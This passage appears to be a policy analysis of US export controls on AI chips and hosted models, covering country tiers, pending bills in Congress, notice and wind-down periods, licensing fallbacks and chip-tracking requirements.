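A country's access would be more secure if the government granting it published its criteria and gave existing customers time to adjust to changes. A statute would do most to prevent sudden reversals by a president. But the export bills that Congress was close to passing in December 2026 would write restrictions on China into law without promising lasting access to countries such as Malaysia or Poland. Officials also have good reasons to keep a list flexible, because smugglers change routes quickly and the threat of a downgrade pushes other governments to cooperate.

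| Design choice | What it makes steadier | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Which countries are in a tier | Whether a country meets the criteria |
| Statute or treaty | The terms, when a president changes course | Bargaining in Congress, and provisions that outlive their purpose |
| Fixed review dates | When a change may come | Whether the listing will continue |
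| Notice and wind-down periods | Existing customers' operations | New customers' access |
| Fallback route | Trade after a country loses its place | Delay, and officials' discretion over each case |
| Tests by company or user | Access for approved firms in a downgraded country | Who really owns or controls each firm |

### Conditions a country can read

BIS put Malaysia under a licence requirement in November 2026 without stating what the country would have to do to have it lifted. Two American think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment, have offered proposals that would fill this gap. According to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), these include letting countries move up a tier by complying with the controls, adopting technical safeguards and aligning with American strategic interests. A government could plan its laws around compliance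 and safeguards, but requiring "alignment" would leave American officials with nearly as much discretion as they have now.

The US government has published conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Besides the cap on volume, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires that the sales take no factory capacity away from American customers and that the recipient screen out unauthorised remote users. A supplier can check these conditions before it applies for a licence. Malaysia's government has no comparable list of steps that would end the licence requirement it faces.

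Published criteria would make it harder for officials to move a country for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute, but there could still be disagreement about whether a country meets them. The EU publishes detailed criteria for its list of countries approved to receive personal data, and the Court of Justice has still twice disagreed with the Commission about the United States. American courts rarely hear disputes over access tiers, so other governments would have to enforce the criteria mainly through diplomacy. If a government met every condition and stayed in the lower tier, it could at least show that it had met them.

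### A law in place of an executive rule

An act of Congress is harder to reverse than a BIS rule. In December 2026 congressional leaders were about to add three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The table gives their main terms, as described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| Bill | What it would do |
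|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
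| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). This was the last approval the leaders needed. On 5 December Jim Banks, the Republican senator who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

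The Overwatch Act would mainly change who can lift a restriction. BIS already refuses by default to license Blackwell chips such as the B200 for China, and the act would stop the administration from dropping that policy on its own. As reported, none of the three bills would give Malaysia a way out of its tier or require BIS to warn a country before downgrading it.

Congress can change course too. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. Support was broader in November 2026, when Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) raised the possibility of a veto-proof majority. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions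 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Once in force, a law can outlast its purpose, as section 1211 has by keeping India in a restrictive computer tier.

A treaty would make a country's access more secure, as European Community membership did for Portugal's exporters. A treaty on chips would almost certainly contain a security exception, though, which the United States would interpret broadly. The Gulf agreements come closest to a treaty, but BIS can still suspend the licences issued under them without notice.

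### Review dates and what happens if nobody acts

A review date lets everyone plan for a possible rule change, but it also lets them time their lobbying. If Congress passes the Overwatch Act in December 2026 and its ban lasts exactly 18 months, the ban will expire around June 2028, five months before a presidential election. Nvidia, Beijing and both parties would know the date in advance.

How long a tier lasts depends heavily on what happens to a country's listing if officials do nothing. If the listing lapses unless they renew it, officials cannot ignore the review, but businesses risk losing the listing suddenly, as they did with Britain's EU data listing in 2025. If listings had to be renewed every 18 months, an investor in a data centre that takes five years to pay for itself would face three expiry dates in that time. If the listing continues unless officials end it, investors face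 less risk, but officials can delay the review. The European Commission published its review of eleven old data listings almost four years late.

Officials can also move the date. On 9 April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed a deadline for chip designers four days before it was due. Companies that had already prepared gained little from doing so, and they have less reason to believe the next deadline. A better arrangement would keep a long review period and require officials to announce their decision a year before the listing expires.

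### Notice for new sales and for existing users

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off its foreign users. More notice would have given customers time to switch to another model.

For chips, advance notice of new restrictions directly weakens security, because buyers can rush their orders. With ninety days' notice in April 2025, Nvidia could have shipped the H20s it had ready for China and probably avoided much of its financial charge, but China would have received the chips that officials wanted to keep out.

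BIS avoided this problem in the November 2026 chip rule by limiting the 90-day grace period to data centres already serving Chinese companies. This kind of wind-down doesn't send more chips abroad, so it harms security much less than advance notice of a sales ban.

Customers cannot stockpile a hosted model, but an attacker could use the notice period before a cutoff to keep exploiting it or to collect its answers for training a copy. A provider that knows its customers could give notice to the hospitals and power companies among them and cut off anonymous accounts immediately.

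The MATCH Act would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The notice period would give ASML and Tokyo Electron time to prepare, but it would also put pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which would have to negotiate under an American deadline.

### Somewhere to go after a downgrade

European firms that lost Privacy Shield could use standard contractual clauses instead. The equivalent fallback for a chip buyer in Malaysia is an individual licence, whose usefulness depends on how well BIS processes it. The United States Studies Centre found that BIS's average processing time for a licence application had risen to 38 days in 2023, while its staff had barely grown. For the 2026 budget, BIS asked for 50% more money and 200 more enforcement agents, who would help catch smugglers but not necessarily speed up licensing.

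A 38-day wait matters little for a building that takes years to plan. Investors worry more about whether BIS will approve the application at all, and faster processing would not remove that doubt. A time limit on objections, like the ten days in section 1211, would help more.

Foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no fallback on 12 June 2026. Before the next emergency, officials could draw up a list of trusted organisations, like the annex used to reopen Mythos 5, that includes utilities, hospitals and cybersecurity agencies in allied countries. Small companies such as Legion LegalTech would probably still be left out.

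### Checking the company, the user or the chip

A headquarters test can protect a firm when its host country is downgraded, as it did for American-owned data centres in Johor. If BIS added Vietnam or India to the list on the same terms, American operators there would be unaffected. A local owner could get this protection only by selling the business to an American parent.

Company tests also need constant checking, because shareholders can sell a company in a day or hide behind a holding company. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The tests can also be as unstable as any country list. The bureau suspended its affiliates rule after about six weeks (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

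Vetting individual users shifts the work to AI companies. Reddie points out that these companies then have to monitor customers, judge their intentions and decide when to step in, although their commercial interests may conflict with public ones. A company might keep a profitable customer it should refuse, or drop a small foreign one because checking it costs too much.

The Chip Security Act would require checks on the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to any foreign country, to show whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose among several methods, including remote location checks and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal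 training, objects that operators could hide evidence before a periodic audit, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by choosing location checks or making its audits unannounced.

Nvidia has started on something similar. In late November it said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for American audits. If such checks worked, officials could see which Malaysian data centres still had their chips and would have less reason to treat every data centre in the country alike, though the checks would not solve the problem of rented computing.

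### A legal process for restricting models

The three bills deal with chips and chipmaking machines. Even the language on remote access reportedly concerns chips in foreign data centres, so it would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would cover remote use of controlled American technology more generally.

After the June directive, people with very different views of AI regulation called for a statute on model restrictions. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and define a process. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wanted Congress to pass a framework. House members had questioned the new use of export powers in their letter of 18 June. As a quicker step, Just Security asked for public guidance on the threat, on what would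 lift the restriction and on whether other models might face the same treatment.

They disagree about how much power the statute should grant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* calls for clear standards but opposes licensing models before release, as the US drug regulator does with drugs, and predicts that Anthropic will propose such licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the directive had already made approval mandatory for one disfavoured company, with no published criteria.

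As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any such process. A statute would give customers abroad written reasons and perhaps a deadline for the government's decision. It would also remove the best legal argument against a foreign-user ban, which is that Congress never authorised one. Officials might cut off access more often if they had clear power to do so, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the existing precedent could already apply to any company selling AI-driven cloud products. Foreign customers would benefit only if the law also limited who could be cut off and for how long.

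### The case for a list that can change quickly

An export list has to respond to people trying to get around it. If smugglers find one country closed, they look for another, and if the list takes a year to amend, they can tell which countries will stay open. The November 2026 chip rule was the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), and it took effect three days after its release. Congress was still negotiating its own response in December.

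Supporters of the June directive make the same argument about models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the letter was a last resort. Anthropic disputed the danger, but if Sacks was right about it, a month of public comment would have left a serious threat in place.

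Uncertainty also gives Washington leverage. In the chip rule, BIS threatens to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres even before the rule was published. A government with a guaranteed place on the list would have less reason to pass such a law. The freedom to change controls also helped in talks with China in June 2025, when the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software in exchange for rare-earth exports.

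These benefits are real, but officials who are free to act quickly may not do so. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The House had voted to control remote access ten months before BIS did. The power to bargain with a restriction also lets a president give it up. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats held a press conference to put pressure on Trump when he met Xi in September 2026. Such worries help explain why members of Congress who want tough controls on China prefer a statute.

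US pressure works better when the other government knows what would satisfy Washington. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its conditions, Malaysia would know which law to pass, and BIS could still downgrade it overnight for breaking them. Giving existing customers a wind-down period and answering license applications on time would not slow new restrictions either. A statute fixing the tier list, or long notice before a sales ban, would slow them. The case against these two measures is strongest for countries where smugglers are already active, because BIS may need to act quickly there.
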